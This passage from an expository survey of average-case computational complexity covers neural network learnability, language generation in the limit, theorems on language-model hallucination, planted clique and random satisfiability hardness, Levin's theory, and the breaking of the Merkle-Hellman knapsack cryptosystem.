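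The theorem concerns fitting this specific network exactly to arbitrary data. Engineers accept approximate fits and use far more nodes. Roughgarden counts neural network training among the cases where worst-case analysis gives poor guidance, because gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, succeeds on problems that researchers had written off as intractable. He expects that special properties of real data and of the training methods explain this success.

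Using a larger network does not generally remove the difficulty. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) describes later theorems that let the learner return any predictor. A hidden network labels the inputs, and the learner has to predict the network's output on new inputs. Under standard hardness assumptions, no polynomial-time method succeeds for every two-layer network and every distribution of inputs. Theorists then studied cases with random weights, random inputs, or both. In the table, "hard" means hard under an unproved assumption.

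| Network that labels the data | Inputs | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, adversary's weights | Adversary's distribution | Hard |
| Two layers, random weights | Distribution chosen after the weights | Hard |
| Two layers, adversary's weights plus noise | Gaussian | Polynomial time |
| Two layers, adversary's weights plus noise | Random 0s and 1s plus noise | Hard |
| Three layers, adversary's weights plus noise | Gaussian | Hard |
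| Fixed number of layers, random weights | Distribution chosen before the weights | Polynomial time for any fixed error |

Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues proved the result in the third row in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021). It resembles the result for the simplex method. The networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm needs weights that avoid certain exact coincidences, which noise removes.

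Daniely and colleagues showed that the resemblance does not extend to networks with three layers, assuming that certain pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator turns a short random string into a much longer one that no fast algorithm can reliably tell from a random string, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. A small network can compute these bits, so a fast, successful learner could predict them. Since nobody can predict truly random bits, the learner could then tell the generator's output from a random string, which the assumption rules out. The result holds even when noise is added to the weights, so the hard networks resemble the solid block of slow inputs in the earlier toy example rather than isolated points like the bad linear programs.

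The last row is the most favourable. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*, drew all the weights at random, as engineers commonly do before training. Each node in a wide random network adds up many independent contributions, so its sum roughly follows a bell curve. A polynomial can then replace the node's function, as long as it is accurate over the range where most of the sums fall. If each polynomial has degree n and the network has i layers, the whole network is close to a single polynomial of degree n^(i−1). Fitting a polynomial of fixed degree takes polynomial time.

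The word "almost" in the title matters because the guaranteed running time rises steeply as the permitted error falls. For three layers, an error of 0.1 and a node function with slope at most 1, that time is the network's size raised to a power of about 10^24, ignoring constants. For some smooth node functions, the power is several dozen.

The second and last rows differ in whether the weights or the input distribution is fixed first. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) showed that two-layer networks with random weights remain hard to learn if an adversary sees the weights before picking the inputs. If the input distribution is fixed before the weights are drawn, random networks of any fixed depth are learnable. Neither case describes photographs and their labels, because no adversary picks the photographs, but they are closely related to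 their labels.

It is also doubtful that random networks are typical. They are easy to learn because they are close to simple polynomials, whereas a network that recognizes faces has weights shaped by training for that task. Even random networks become hard to learn as depth increases. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) proves that, for nodes that output only a sign, learnability falls exponentially with the number of layers. Experiments with current training methods showed the same sharp drop.

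Another approach restricts the rule instead of randomizing it. A rule has low intrinsic dimension if it depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs. Blum and Rivest's three-node network depends on two, since its answer is determined by two weighted sums. In *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2024), the learner has to do nearly as well as the best such rule does when small Gaussian noise shifts the inputs. Efficient learning is then possible for a wide class of these rules if the inputs are bounded or rarely extreme. Nearly all earlier efficient methods needed much stronger assumptions, such as Gaussian inputs. The same analysis also gave faster algorithms without noise for rules that combine several yes-or-no conditions, provided no example lies close to a boundary. The 1988 theorem is therefore less of an obstacle for rules that do not depend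 on very fine distinctions between examples.

### Identifying a language and generating from it

In 1967 Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out the rules of a language from examples alone. A language here is any set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, and an adversary secretly picks one of them, K. The adversary presents the strings of K one by one, in any order, but must eventually present every string. After each one, the learner guesses which candidate is K. The learner identifies K in the limit if its guesses are all correct from some point on, though it is never told when it has reached that point.

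Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for simple families of languages. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the proof with sets of integers. Suppose the candidates include the set of all integers and, for every s, the set of integers from −s upwards. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up". The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail when that is the true language. The adversary then presents −1 and continues upwards until the guess changes to "−1 and up", then presents −2, and so on. The adversary eventually lists every integer, so K is the set of all integers, but the learner keeps returning to wrong guesses.

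Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that identification is no easier when the strings are drawn independently at random from an unknown distribution, if that distribution can be anything. In the integer example, very negative numbers may be so unlikely that they appear far too late. Some linguists cited Gold's theorem as evidence that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept the same adversary but changed the learner's goal. Their learner only has to produce, from some point on, new strings that belong to K, without naming the language. In the integer example this is trivial, since any number larger than those seen so far will do. It is still easy if the candidates are all the infinite arithmetic progressions, such as 3, 7, 11 and so on. Once the learner has seen two different numbers, it can take the largest so far, m, and any smaller number it has seen,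 x, and output m + (m − x), which is new and must belong to the progression.

They proved that generation is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Generating from the first language on the list that contains all the strings seen so far fails if that language contains all of K and other strings too, because no example will ever rule it out.

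*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) briefly describes the method that works. At step n, the algorithm looks at the first n candidates and discards any that lack a string it has seen. Of the rest, it keeps only those that are subsets of every remaining candidate listed before them. The kept languages form a nested chain, and the algorithm outputs a new string from the smallest one. It eventually discards every candidate listed before the target language K that does not contain all of K, so K joins the chain after finitely many steps. From then on, the smallest language in the chain is K or a subset of K, so the output is correct.

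Identification can also be harder than generation when the list of candidate languages is short. Suppose there are two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner can identify the right one in the limit by guessing "even" until a string of odd length appears, but no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess. Generation requires no examples, since any new string of even length belongs to both languages. For any finite list of languages, some fixed number of examples is enough for generation.

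An algorithm that meets the weaker goal may generate strings from an ever smaller part of K, like a chatbot that avoids errors by repeating a few safe kinds of sentence. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues showed that for many collections of languages, a broad class of generators must either produce some invalid strings or leave out part of the language. Much of the difficulty Gold identified therefore returns when the algorithm must cover the whole language.

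*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that tolerating errors also makes generation possible for some uncountable collections of languages. No generator for these collections can stop making errors after finitely many steps, but one can succeed if it is allowed to keep making errors at a rate that falls to zero.

### Whether language models must hallucinate

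Language models also produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, and several theorems appear to conflict on whether this is unavoidable. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a model as a computable function from prompts to answers, and the truth as another function, f, that gives the one right answer to each prompt. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

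The models can be listed as h₀, h₁, h₂, …, with a separate entry for every stage of each model's training, and the prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Let f(s) be the correct answer to prompt s. We choose f(s₀) to be any string other than h₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) to be any string that neither h₀ nor h₁ gives in answer to s₁, and so on. Model h₅, for example, is then wrong on s₅ and every later prompt. The same construction works against any single computable model, so for each one there is a computable f that it gets wrong on infinitely many prompts.

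The construction defines the truth as whatever the listed models fail to answer. This gives no reason to think that the truth about chemistry or railway timetables has the same form. Xu and colleagues also list tasks that no model can finish in polynomial time, such as writing out all 2^n strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. They acknowledge that their approach offers little insight into probabilities. They also note that the theorem does not apply to models that consult outside sources, and that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

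Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. No program can compute this truth, because that program would itself be a model without errors. But they argue that the number of prompts a model gets wrong is a poor measure, because an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny total probability. If prompt number i comes up with probability 1/2^i, a model that is right on the first twenty prompts and wrong on all the others errs about once in a million uses.

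Their own theorem describes a single training method that works whatever the correct answers are and however the prompts are distributed. Given enough correct examples, it brings the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The method memorizes its training examples, which works because almost all the probability lies on prompts below some length, and with enough data nearly all the likely ones among them will have appeared in training.

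The amount of training data needed can be astronomical. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 prompts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also proved that no training method avoids this exponential growth in general. With less data, every method has an expected error rate of at least one half for some set of correct answers and some distribution of prompts. They conclude that useful guarantees need assumptions about natural language. Their result that enough data can make hallucinations rare soundly answers the diagonal argument, because it shows that infinitely many errors need not matter. However, it does not show that anyone can make hallucinations rare with the data that exist.

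A third line of work quantifies the error rate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch. (This is Adam Kalai, not the Kalai who reported on the Hirsch conjecture.) They assume ideal training data, free of errors and drawn from the same distribution as the facts. They also assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

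Under these conditions, the hallucination rate must be close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Alan Turing used this share to estimate the total probability of things not yet seen. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A calibrated model still assigns probability to statements of that unseen kind, but it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

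Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". For questions about birthdays, their bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and N is a billion, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least about 19% of its responses wrong. For every training method, the bound holds with at least 99% probability over randomly chosen facts and training data. An efficient method nearly achieves the bound.

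This result rests on a reduction that turns any language model into a classifier of true and false statements, which counts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus the model's miscalibration and small corrections. A calibrated model therefore has to produce false statements wherever the training data give no way to tell them from true ones.

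The theorems differ mainly in the order of their quantifiers:

| Work | Claim |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | For every model, there is a truth on which it errs on infinitely many prompts |
| Suzuki and colleagues | There is a training method that, for every truth and every distribution of prompts, makes errors as rare as desired, given enough correct data |
| Kalai and colleagues | For every training method and nearly every random draw of facts and data, the error rate is at least about the share of one-time facts minus miscalibration |

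Kalai and Vempala's bound does not assume that training data differ from the real world, although Suzuki and colleagues set it aside on that ground. The two results are compatible because Suzuki and colleagues allow unlimited data. As the number of examples from a fixed distribution grows, the share of facts that appear only once shrinks towards zero, and the lower bound shrinks with it. That share can remain large in datasets of realistic size. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, the fraction of entries that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows.

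The statistical bound therefore confirms a difficulty on random inputs, which the diagonal argument could not do, but only for arbitrary facts and calibrated models. It does not explain errors in arithmetic, or invented references to well-known articles, which appear many times in the training data. A system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem does not apply to this system because it is a badly calibrated predictor of text.

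Calibration is a natural result of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. If the calibration error δ were large, the model could improve its predictions by rescaling some of its probabilities. Later training can change this. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained.

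"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the remaining errors largely to scoring. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so on those a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper proposes stating a confidence target in each question and penalizing errors accordingly. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

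## Problems hard on typical inputs too

Linear programs, knapsacks and some neural networks become tractable with noise or random data. For other problems, decades of work on random inputs have produced no fast algorithm, and many researchers believe none exists. The standard example is the planted clique problem.

### A clique hidden in a random network

A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to each other. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network is NP-hard. In the planted version, a coin flip decides whether to link each pair of n points. Someone then picks k points at random and adds every missing link among them. The solver sees only the finished network and has to find the k points, or at least distinguish the network from a purely random one.

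The largest clique that arises by chance in a random network of n points has about 2 log₂ n points, so a planted clique must be larger than that to stand out. For n = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 40, but direct counting gives about 33 because the formula ignores smaller terms. A network of this size contains about 130 cliques of 33 points on average, and fewer than one such network in 2,000 contains a clique of 34.

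Exhaustive search can therefore detect a planted clique of 40 points, but a million points contain about 10^192 sets of that size. A search that builds cliques one point at a time would still pass through about 10^47 cliques. *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, a 2025 survey by Alexander Wein, gives the general running time of exhaustive search as n^(O(log n)), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n.

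Known fast algorithms can find a clique only if it has at least roughly √n points, which is 1,000 in a random network of a million points. The simplest algorithm picks the points with the most links. Each point in this network has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of 500, and belonging to a clique of k points adds about k/2 more. A clique of 40 therefore adds about 20 links per point, too few to distinguish from random variation. A clique of 1,000 adds about one standard deviation, but about 1,350 ordinary points exceed the average by three or more. Counting links therefore works only for cliques of several thousand points. Better methods combine evidence from the whole network, such as by using the eigenvectors of its table of links.

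*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives the best known trade-off between clique size and running time. The last column omits constant factors.

| Clique size | Points when n = 1,000,000 | Running time | Steps when n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 √n | 607 | n^2.00 | 10^12 |
| 0.332 √n | 332 | n^2.37 | 10^14 |
| 0.152 √n | 152 | n^3.25 | 3 × 10^19 |
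| 0.076 √n | 76 | n^4.20 | 2 × 10^25 |

Guessing explains why smaller cliques take longer to find. The solver can guess that a point belongs to the clique and keep only that point's neighbours. If the guess is right, the rest of the clique survives and about half of the other points drop out, so the ratio of the clique's size to the square root of the network's size grows by a factor of √2. For a clique of k points in a network of n, a random guess is right with probability k/n, or about 1/√n, so each guess multiplies the running time by about √n.

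For any fixed fraction of √n, some polynomial-time algorithm can therefore find a planted clique of that size. The planted clique conjecture concerns cliques that shrink relative to √n as the network grows. In a common form, it states that no polynomial-time algorithm finds or detects cliques of size n^(1/2−ε), for any fixed ε above zero. The conjecture describes how running time grows with n, and the distinction between the two kinds of clique disappears at a single network size. When n is a million, for example, n^0.4 and 0.25√n are both about 250. The conjecture was still unrefuted in November 2026, when *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) combined a stronger version with a second conjecture to build an encryption scheme.

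### Evidence from restricted algorithms

Nobody has derived the conjecture from P ≠ NP. *The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem* (2019) notes that no NP-hardness proof exists for cliques much smaller than √n. Such proofs also face general obstacles. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that reductions that fix all their queries to the average-case solver in advance cannot base average-case hardness on an NP-complete problem, unless another widely held belief about complexity classes is false. Researchers have instead proved that particular families of algorithms fail.

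One family consists of low-degree polynomials. Write each possible link as a variable that is 1 if the link is present and 0 if it is absent. The total number of links is then a polynomial of degree 1, and the number of triangles has degree 3. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, define the advantage of degree-D polynomials as the largest possible value, over all such polynomials f, of

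(mean of f with the planted structure − mean of f without it) / (standard deviation of f without it).

The total number of links in a random million-point network has a standard deviation of about 354,000. A planted clique of 1,000 points adds about 250,000 links, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score of 0.7. A clique of 40 adds 390 links and scores 0.001. More elaborate polynomials count triangles, trees and other shapes, with a plus or minus sign on each copy so that the counts average zero in a random network. For a clique of k points in a network of n points, a shape with v corners has a score proportional to (k/√n)^v, so larger shapes carry less information when k is below √n and more when it is above. Tselil Schramm and Wein proved in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (2020) that polynomials of degree around log n recover cliques well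 above √n and fail well below it.

Sum-of-squares algorithms are a more powerful family. To test whether a clique of size k could exist, the method searches for pretend probabilities that each small group of points belongs to it. These numbers must pass every consistency check involving at most d points. If no numbers pass, there is no such clique. A larger d allows more checks, but the running time is n^(O(d)). Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that, in random networks, suitable numbers exist for k not far below √n, so the method cannot rule out cliques of that size, even though the largest real clique has only about 2 log₂ n points. Kunisky and Mao point out that the proof covers cliques only up to size n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)), for a constant c, which leaves a narrow range below √n open.

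These theorems don't depend on unproved assumptions, and the families of algorithms they cover include many of the standard methods for such problems. They don't directly apply to algorithms outside those families.

### Random satisfiability

Random satisfiability has a similar gap. A random 3SAT formula has n variables and m clauses. Each clause lists three random variables with a random required value for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them has its required value. Any given setting of the variables satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of settings that satisfy the whole formula is 2^n (7/8)^m. Above 5.19 clauses per variable, this number falls towards zero as n grows, so nearly all such formulas are unsatisfiable. Bogdanov and Trevisan report that in experiments, random formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.26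 clauses per variable.

Above the changeover, an algorithm that always answered "unsatisfiable" would almost always be right. The hard task is to prove most formulas unsatisfiable without ever rejecting a satisfiable one. For formulas with n variables, the best fast methods in Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey need about n^(3/2) clauses. With a million variables, that means a billion clauses, though 4.3 million are enough to make most formulas unsatisfiable. Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson proved that with noticeably fewer than n^(3/2) clauses, the length of resolution proofs, a standard type, is exponential in a power of n. Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed that short proofs of another kind exist above about n^(7/5) clauses, or 250 million for a million variables, but did not give a fast way to find them.

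The 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not close this gap. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new algorithms' running time as 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), which is still far above any polynomial.

Most formulas with k variables per clause are satisfiable up to a changeover at about 2^k ln 2 clauses per variable, and below it the task is to find a solution. The fast algorithms known when Bogdanov and Trevisan wrote worked only up to a constant times 2^k/k clauses per variable. They reported a conjecture that fast algorithms would reach the changeover, but later work on the geometry of the solutions has given reasons to doubt it.

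That work concerns the overlap gap property, which physicists and computer scientists discovered in random satisfiability in the mid-2000s. As Li and Schramm (2024) define it in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, a single input has the property if any two near-optimal solutions are either almost the same or very different, and at least one pair is very different.

Such a gap defeats stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. Replacing the clauses of a random formula one at a time eventually produces an unrelated formula. A stable algorithm's answer changes gradually along the way, and its final answer is normally far from its first, so at some point it must be at a middling distance from the first. If no pair of solutions along the path has a middling distance, the algorithm must fail somewhere. *The Overlap Gap Property*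 (2021), a survey by David Gamarnik, describes an extended version of the property that covers a whole collection of related inputs, such as the formulas along this path.

Li and Schramm report that such gaps often begin where known algorithms start to fail. In sparse random networks, for example, the largest set of points with no links between them is about twice as big as any that known fast algorithms reliably find, and a version of the gap appears just above the size those algorithms reach. Such gaps are also consistent with the known limits for random satisfiability.

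### Where the evidence misled

Systems of random linear equations have long been an exception to the usual signs of hardness. Each equation specifies whether the sum of a few 0-or-1 variables is odd or even. The solutions have an overlap gap, and low-degree polynomials do no better than chance at telling solvable systems from random ones, yet the schoolbook method of eliminating variables solves the problem quickly. Lattice methods, which search for short vectors in a regular grid of points, have also succeeded beyond the predicted limits on some problems, including a clustering task that sum-of-squares methods cannot solve.

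Many researchers set these cases aside because the algorithms are fragile. Elimination fails if noise corrupts even a small fraction of the equations, and the lattice methods also fail under slight noise. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins proposed a conjecture that allowed for such exceptions. It applies to planted structures that are equally likely to appear anywhere in a network, after a fixed share of the links has been randomly replaced. Under the conjecture, if degree-D polynomials still have no useful advantage, no algorithm much faster than n^D can reliably detect the structure.

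Buhai and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a network that hides the values of a secret polynomial. For example, if someone draws a random straight line, its heights at two chosen places are independent, and only a third height can reveal that the points lie on a line. Likewise, no test that examines at most m + 1 values of a random polynomial of degree m can distinguish them from independent random values. Error-correction methods can still recover the polynomial when noise has corrupted most of its values. In the network version, polynomial tests have zero advantage up to a degree close to n, so the conjecture predicted a nearly exponential running time, but the actual algorithm takes n^(O(log n)).

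That result left open whether low-degree polynomials correctly predict what polynomial-time algorithms can do. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) showed that in general they do not. Mao's networks also hide algebraic structure, and polynomials have zero advantage in detecting it up to degree about (log n)², or any higher fixed power of log n. But a simple test detects the structure in time proportional to the size of the network, even with a small constant rate of noise. The test multiplies small groups of entries and checks whether the resulting columns satisfy a linear relation.

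The overlap gap property has misled researchers even on a problem without obvious algebraic structure. Li and Schramm proved that the shortest-path problem in sparse random networks has this property. Near-shortest routes are either almost identical or almost completely separate, because two that shared half their links would form a short loop near one end, and such loops are rare. Yet standard algorithms find the shortest path quickly. These algorithms are not stable, since changing one link can switch the answer to an entirely different route.

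Some polynomials of degree below log n also solve the shortest path problem on most random networks. They are consistent with the lower bounds, which rule out only polynomials with an extremely small chance of failure. Li and Schramm say that later work partly closed this gap by ruling out even moderately reliable low-degree methods for several problems, including finding large cliques in random networks.

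The theorems about restricted algorithms remain true, but the counterexamples refute the general rule that when low-degree polynomials fail, every fast, noise-tolerant algorithm fails. Buhai and colleagues still accept a vanishing advantage as evidence of hardness, and Mao suggests repairing the conjecture by excluding hidden algebraic structure. That is reasonable for planted clique, where nobody has found such structure and decades of direct attempts have failed. But the evidence now depends more on those failed attempts and less on a general law than it did before 2025.

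### Levin's hardest average-case problem

Leonid Levin's theory, published in 1986, uses reductions to relate average-case problems to one another, as the theory of NP-completeness does for worst-case problems. Each problem consists of a question and a distribution of inputs. A reduction translates inputs of one problem into inputs of a second. It must preserve the answers and must not produce rare inputs of the second problem too often. Suppose a solver for the second problem fails on one random input in a million. If the translation produces no input more than 1,000 times as often as the second distribution does, the solver fails on at most one translated input in 1,000. In general, the permitted factor is a polynomial in the input size.

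Levin proved that some problems are complete in this sense, so a fast average-case solver for one of them would yield such solvers for a whole class of problems. Bogdanov and Trevisan present the proof for bounded halting. The input to this problem is a program M that may make guesses, a string x and a time limit t. The task is to decide whether some sequence of guesses leads M to accept x within t steps. M and x are chosen at random.

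The main obstacle is that the original problem's inputs may be far from uniformly random. The reduction therefore compresses them, giving an input of probability p a code of at most 1 + log₂(1/p) bits. An input of probability 1/8, for example, gets at most four bits. A random four-bit string equals a given four-bit code with probability 1/16, which is within a factor of two of 1/8. The codes are thus close enough to random strings for the reduction to work, and M decodes each one before solving the original problem.

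If bounded halting is easy on average for randomly written programs, so is every NP problem under every distribution whose cumulative probabilities a fast algorithm can compute. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin extended this to all distributions from which a fast algorithm can draw samples. However, few people need to analyse randomly written programs, and Bogdanov and Trevisan acknowledge that the theory reveals little about natural problems under natural distributions, such as random 3SAT. If even one NP problem is hard on average under a distribution that a fast algorithm can sample, then every NP-hard problem is hard on average under some such distribution, but that distribution may be very artificial.

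### Inputs with short descriptions

As noted earlier, the average case can be as hard as the worst under a distribution that favours inputs with short programs. This universal distribution gives an input x a weight of 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost always need a program of about a million bits. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that for any algorithm that always stops, there is a constant c such that

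average time on inputs of length n ≥ (worst-case time on inputs of length n) / c.

The reason is the same as for errors, except that the short program runs the algorithm on every input of length n and prints the slowest one. The program's length is fixed apart from the number n, so the slowest input gets at least a fixed share of the total weight of inputs of that length. That input alone keeps the average running time within a constant factor of the worst case.

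The constant can be very large. If the program needs 100 bits beyond the description of n, the slowest input's share of the probability is about 2^(−100), and the average could be 10^30 times smaller than the worst case. The Klee-Minty cube with 50 variables takes about 10^15 pivots, so at that share it would add far less than one pivot to the average. The theorem describes growth as n increases and is little use for predicting the average at a particular size.

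Li and Vitányi's main example is Quicksort, which picks one item, splits the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeats the process on each group. If it always picks the first item, it needs about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order, but 499,500 if they are already sorted. Sorted lists have short descriptions and are common in practice, so the random-order average is a poor guide to practical performance. Programmers avoid the problem by choosing the item at random or using another method. Insertion sort needs only 999 comparisons for the same sorted list, so structure that slows one algorithm may be ideal for another.

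Li and Vitányi argue that the universal distribution is a better model of real inputs than the uniform one. For every distribution P that a computer can approximate from below, there is a constant c with P(x) ≤ c·2^(−K(x)) for all x. Any input that is likely in practice therefore also has substantial probability under the universal distribution. But an input with a short description can have substantial universal probability and still never occur in a given application. Hardness under the universal distribution therefore shows only that some describable source of inputs would be hard.

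The universal distribution also doesn't account for how long an input takes to produce. The program in the proof has to try all 2^n binary inputs of length n, which no real source could do for large n. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, studied a version that counts only programs running within a time limit. Under a hardness assumption, a fast algorithm can sample from this version, and it still covers every other distribution that fast algorithms can sample. An input that slows an algorithm down is then guaranteed substantial weight only if a short program can produce that input quickly. Short programs can quickly produce both sorted lists and Klee-Minty cubes, but only sorted lists regularly occur in ordinary use.

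## How cryptography carries worst-case hardness over to random keys

Cryptographers need a fast way to generate problems that are almost always hard. A user makes a key by drawing random numbers, and an attacker has to solve only the problem those numbers define. If half of all keys are easy to break, the system is useless, however hard the other half are.

Bogdanov and Trevisan note that encryption and digital signatures are impossible without one-way functions. A computer can evaluate a one-way function f quickly, but given f(x) for a random x, no fast algorithm has more than a tiny chance of finding an input that produces f(x).

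A function that is NP-hard to invert can still fail this test. In one of their examples, the input is a logical formula and a setting of its variables, and the output is the formula and whether the setting satisfies it. Anyone who could invert this function on every output could solve satisfiability. But a random setting satisfies a random 3SAT formula of 100 clauses with probability (7/8)^100, or about one in 630,000. The output is therefore nearly always "not satisfied", and an attacker can invert it by choosing a setting that violates any one clause.

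### A hard problem with easy keys

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first two public-key systems, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner of a private key can read it. They used an NP-complete version of the knapsack problem, which asks which of several given weights add up to a given total. To encrypt a string of bits, the sender adds up the public weights in the positions where the string has a 1 and transmits the total.

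The receiver needs a shortcut, so the private key is an easy knapsack in which each weight exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones. If the weights are 2, 5, 9 and 20, a total of 31 must include the 20, since the others add up to only 16. The remaining 11 must include the 9, which leaves 2, the first weight.

To disguise these weights, the receiver multiplies each by 18 and keeps the remainder after division by 41, which gives the public weights 36, 8, 39 and 32. The message 1011 becomes 36 + 39 + 32 = 107. Multiplying by 16 undoes multiplication by 18, because 16 × 18 = 288 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 41. The receiver computes 107 × 16 = 1,712, divides by 41 to get the remainder 31, and recovers the message from it.

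A full-size key had about 100 weights of 200 bits each. Odlyzko explains in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* that this size seemed safe because the best general algorithm needed on the order of 2^50 steps. The system could also run more than 100 times faster than RSA, its main rival.

Adi Shamir announced an attack in 1982 that exploits the relation between each public weight a and its secret weight b. Multiplying a by 16 gives b plus a multiple of 41, so 16a = b + 41k for some whole number k. Dividing by 41a and rearranging gives 16/41 − k/a = b/(41a). Since b is comparatively small, every fraction k/a lies just below 16/41, which is about 0.3902.

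| Secret weight b | Public weight a | k | k/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 14 | 0.3889 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.3750 |
| 9 | 39 | 15 | 0.3846 |
| 20 | 32 | 12 | 0.3750 |

At full size, the fractions for the five smallest secret weights agree to within about 2^(−300), although their denominators have only 200 bits. Unrelated fractions with such denominators would almost never be so close, so usually only one set of values for k fits. Shamir realized that, by a theorem of Hendrik Lenstra, these values can be found in polynomial time, because the number of unknowns stays at five however long the key is.

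The attacker does not need the receiver's original numbers. In the small example, any fraction between 7/18 and 9/23 works as well as 16/41. For example, with 23/59, the attacker multiplies the public weights by 23, takes the remainders after dividing by 59, and gets 2, 7, 12 and 28, which is another easy knapsack. The same steps turn the intercepted total of 107 into 42, which is 2 + 12 + 28 and again gives 1011.

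Shamir (1983) showed in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem* that his attack solves almost all of the knapsack problems the cryptosystem generates. Lagarias proved that one variant of the attack breaks at least a fraction 1 − c/n of keys with n weights, where c depends on how efficiently the system encodes messages. The attack relied on Lenstra's algorithm, which was too slow to use in practice, but faster lattice methods soon replaced it. Bi, Su and colleagues (2025) recovered whole messages at typical key sizes in under a second on a laptop in *A simple and efficient attack on the Merkle-Hellman knapsack cryptosystem*.

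Many random knapsacks are also easy to solve, so disguising the keys better would not have solved the whole problem. A knapsack's density is the number of weights divided by the number of bits in the largest weight, so 100 weights of 200 bits have a density of about 0.5. Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko showed in 1985 how to solve nearly all knapsacks with density below 0.6463, given a way to find short vectors in a lattice. Later work raised the limit to 0.9408.

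The knapsack system had no proof that breaking it was NP-hard. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi published a system in 1980 that had such a proof, but the proof covered only attackers who could break every key. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2018) reports that Abraham Lempel had already shown how to break the system for most keys.

### Making every discrete logarithm random

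The discrete logarithm avoids this problem because anyone can turn a particular instance into a random one. Given a prime p, a base g and an exponent x, computing the remainder when g^x is divided by p is quick, taking at most about 400 multiplications for a 200-bit prime. The discrete logarithm problem is to find x from that remainder, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it on an ordinary computer.

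With p = 23 and g = 5, the powers of g produce all 22 non-zero remainders on division by 23. Suppose someone wants the x for which 5^x leaves remainder 18, but the available solver fails on 18. They choose a random number r, say 7. Since 5^7 leaves 17, they multiply 18 by 17 to get 306, which leaves 7. The solver works on 7 and returns 19. Subtracting r gives 19 − 7 = 12, and 5^12 leaves 18. If the subtraction gives a negative number, adding 22 corrects it.

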